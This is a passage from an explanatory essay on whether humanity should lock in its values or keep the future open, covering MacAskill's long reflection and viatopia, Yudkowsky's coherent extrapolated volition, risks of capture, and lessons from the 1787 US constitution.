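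Let r be the chance that waiting would replace right values with wrong ones. Waiting is now better only if (1 − p)q − pr is greater than 0.025, meaning that it raises the overall chance of ending up with the right values by more than 2.5 percentage points. If q is 50%, a government that is 60% sure of its values should wait if r is below about 29%, while one that is 90% sure should wait only if r is below about 2.8%. A weak influence may therefore be enough to justify waiting for people with serious doubts but not for people with very few. Fanatics have very few doubts, so the rulers most willing to make their values permanent may have the least reason for confidence.

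### Ways of deciding later

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, proposed in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and permanent collapse, and then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best. He and MacAskill call this second stage the long reflection. MacAskill wrote in his 2022 book that it would be worth spending many centuries on it before doing anything irreversible.

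MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of viatopia, his name for the waystation he thinks humanity should aim for. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), he says the reflection need not take long in calendar time, because machines could do so much of the thinking. He also defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A society with a 60% chance of that outcome would qualify even with a 40% chance of a worthless future.

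MacAskill describes what such a society would need using John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things rational people want whatever else they want. A society might similarly want wealth, scientific knowledge and ways of avoiding war, whatever future its people wanted. Those who hoped to settle in the towns and those who hoped never to settle could agree on these things before agreeing on a destination.

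Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours in February 2026, compared this to a constitutional convention, where people founding a country may find it easier to agree on how to make decisions than on what to decide. MacAskill liked the analogy. The Americans who met in Philadelphia in 1787 chose a system that allowed debate and amendment rather than giving permanent power to one family. MacAskill calls this kind of arrangement "lock-out" because it fixes something to keep other choices open. Another example he suggests is a ban on settling other star systems before 2100, since the first settlers might gain an advantage that nobody could later undo.

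Yudkowsky had proposed a different way to avoid deciding humanity's destiny in advance. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he argued that a powerful AI should act on the wishes people would share if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, rather than on its programmers' own morality. He meant this only as a starting point, which those wishes could later replace. But the AI would predict the result of people's reflection instead of waiting for them to carry it out. If the prediction were wrong, people might have trouble noticing, because they would not have worked through the reasons themselves.

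David Mathers, commenting on MacAskill's essay, asked why people who are so bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill partly answers this in the essay by pointing out that lost travellers can know they should climb to higher ground without knowing where they should go. That works for goods such as peace and knowledge. It works less well for his hope that better arguments will win, because people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, as Wei Dai objected in another comment. Dai also thinks that people often adopt moral views to gain status and that few will admit it. If so, a very long debate might just make people better at competing for status.

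Hanson objects that any authority strong enough to keep the world safe and hold back competition for centuries would also be strong enough to impose its own values. He thinks values would converge much faster under such an authority than under competition. MacAskill himself wants power to be widely distributed, partly because a supreme ruler would seldom face anyone willing to disagree. His biggest worry about distributing power is extortion, since somebody could threaten to do something terrible unless others paid them.

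### The risks of staying open

An order that stays open can drift into something worse. Demagogues might win the debate, or each generation might give up a small freedom that the next one doesn't miss. People might also deliberate for so long that they never act on anything they learn, although this would be a smaller loss if they lived well in the meantime.

Capture is probably the greatest danger. Suppose an open society has a 0.1% chance each year of falling to a group that can make its own rule permanent. It then has about a 63% chance of falling within a thousand years, and about one chance in 22,000 of still being open after ten thousand. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue more generally that a society with a fixed yearly chance of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. Unless people can keep reducing the danger, refusing to lock anything in only leaves the decision to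 whoever seizes power first.

Even a modest risk of capture can change the result of the earlier example. Suppose waiting brings a 5% chance that a dictator takes over and makes the future worth nothing. If q is 50% and nothing else can go wrong, a government that is 60% sure of its values should still wait (77.8, against 68 for adopting them now). But one that is 90% sure should adopt them now (92, against 89.2 for waiting). MacAskill acknowledges in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that refusing to lock in one's values can look morally reckless, because it means accepting some risk that fascists will take over later. However, fascists could give the same reason for locking in their own values.

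A middle course is to fix only what keeps later choices possible. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox in his book, because we would need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. He says, in a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), that if lock-in is coming anyway, we should push for values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory", but that it would be better to remove the risk altogether. Finnveden and his colleagues also think we might want to make some basic human rights permanent. A permanent ban on private armies, or a permanent right to criticise the government, would rule out some futures but make it harder for anyone to rule out all the others.

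People can still choose the wrong protections, as the Philadelphia convention did. Its delegates made most of the constitution open to amendment, but they barred any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of slaves before 1808. They also guaranteed every state an equal vote in the Senate unless it agreed to give that up. The protection for the slave trade was far worse, but it had an expiry date, and Congress banned the trade as soon as it was allowed to. The Senate rule does not expire, so California still has only as many senators as Wyoming, despite having about 67 times as many people.
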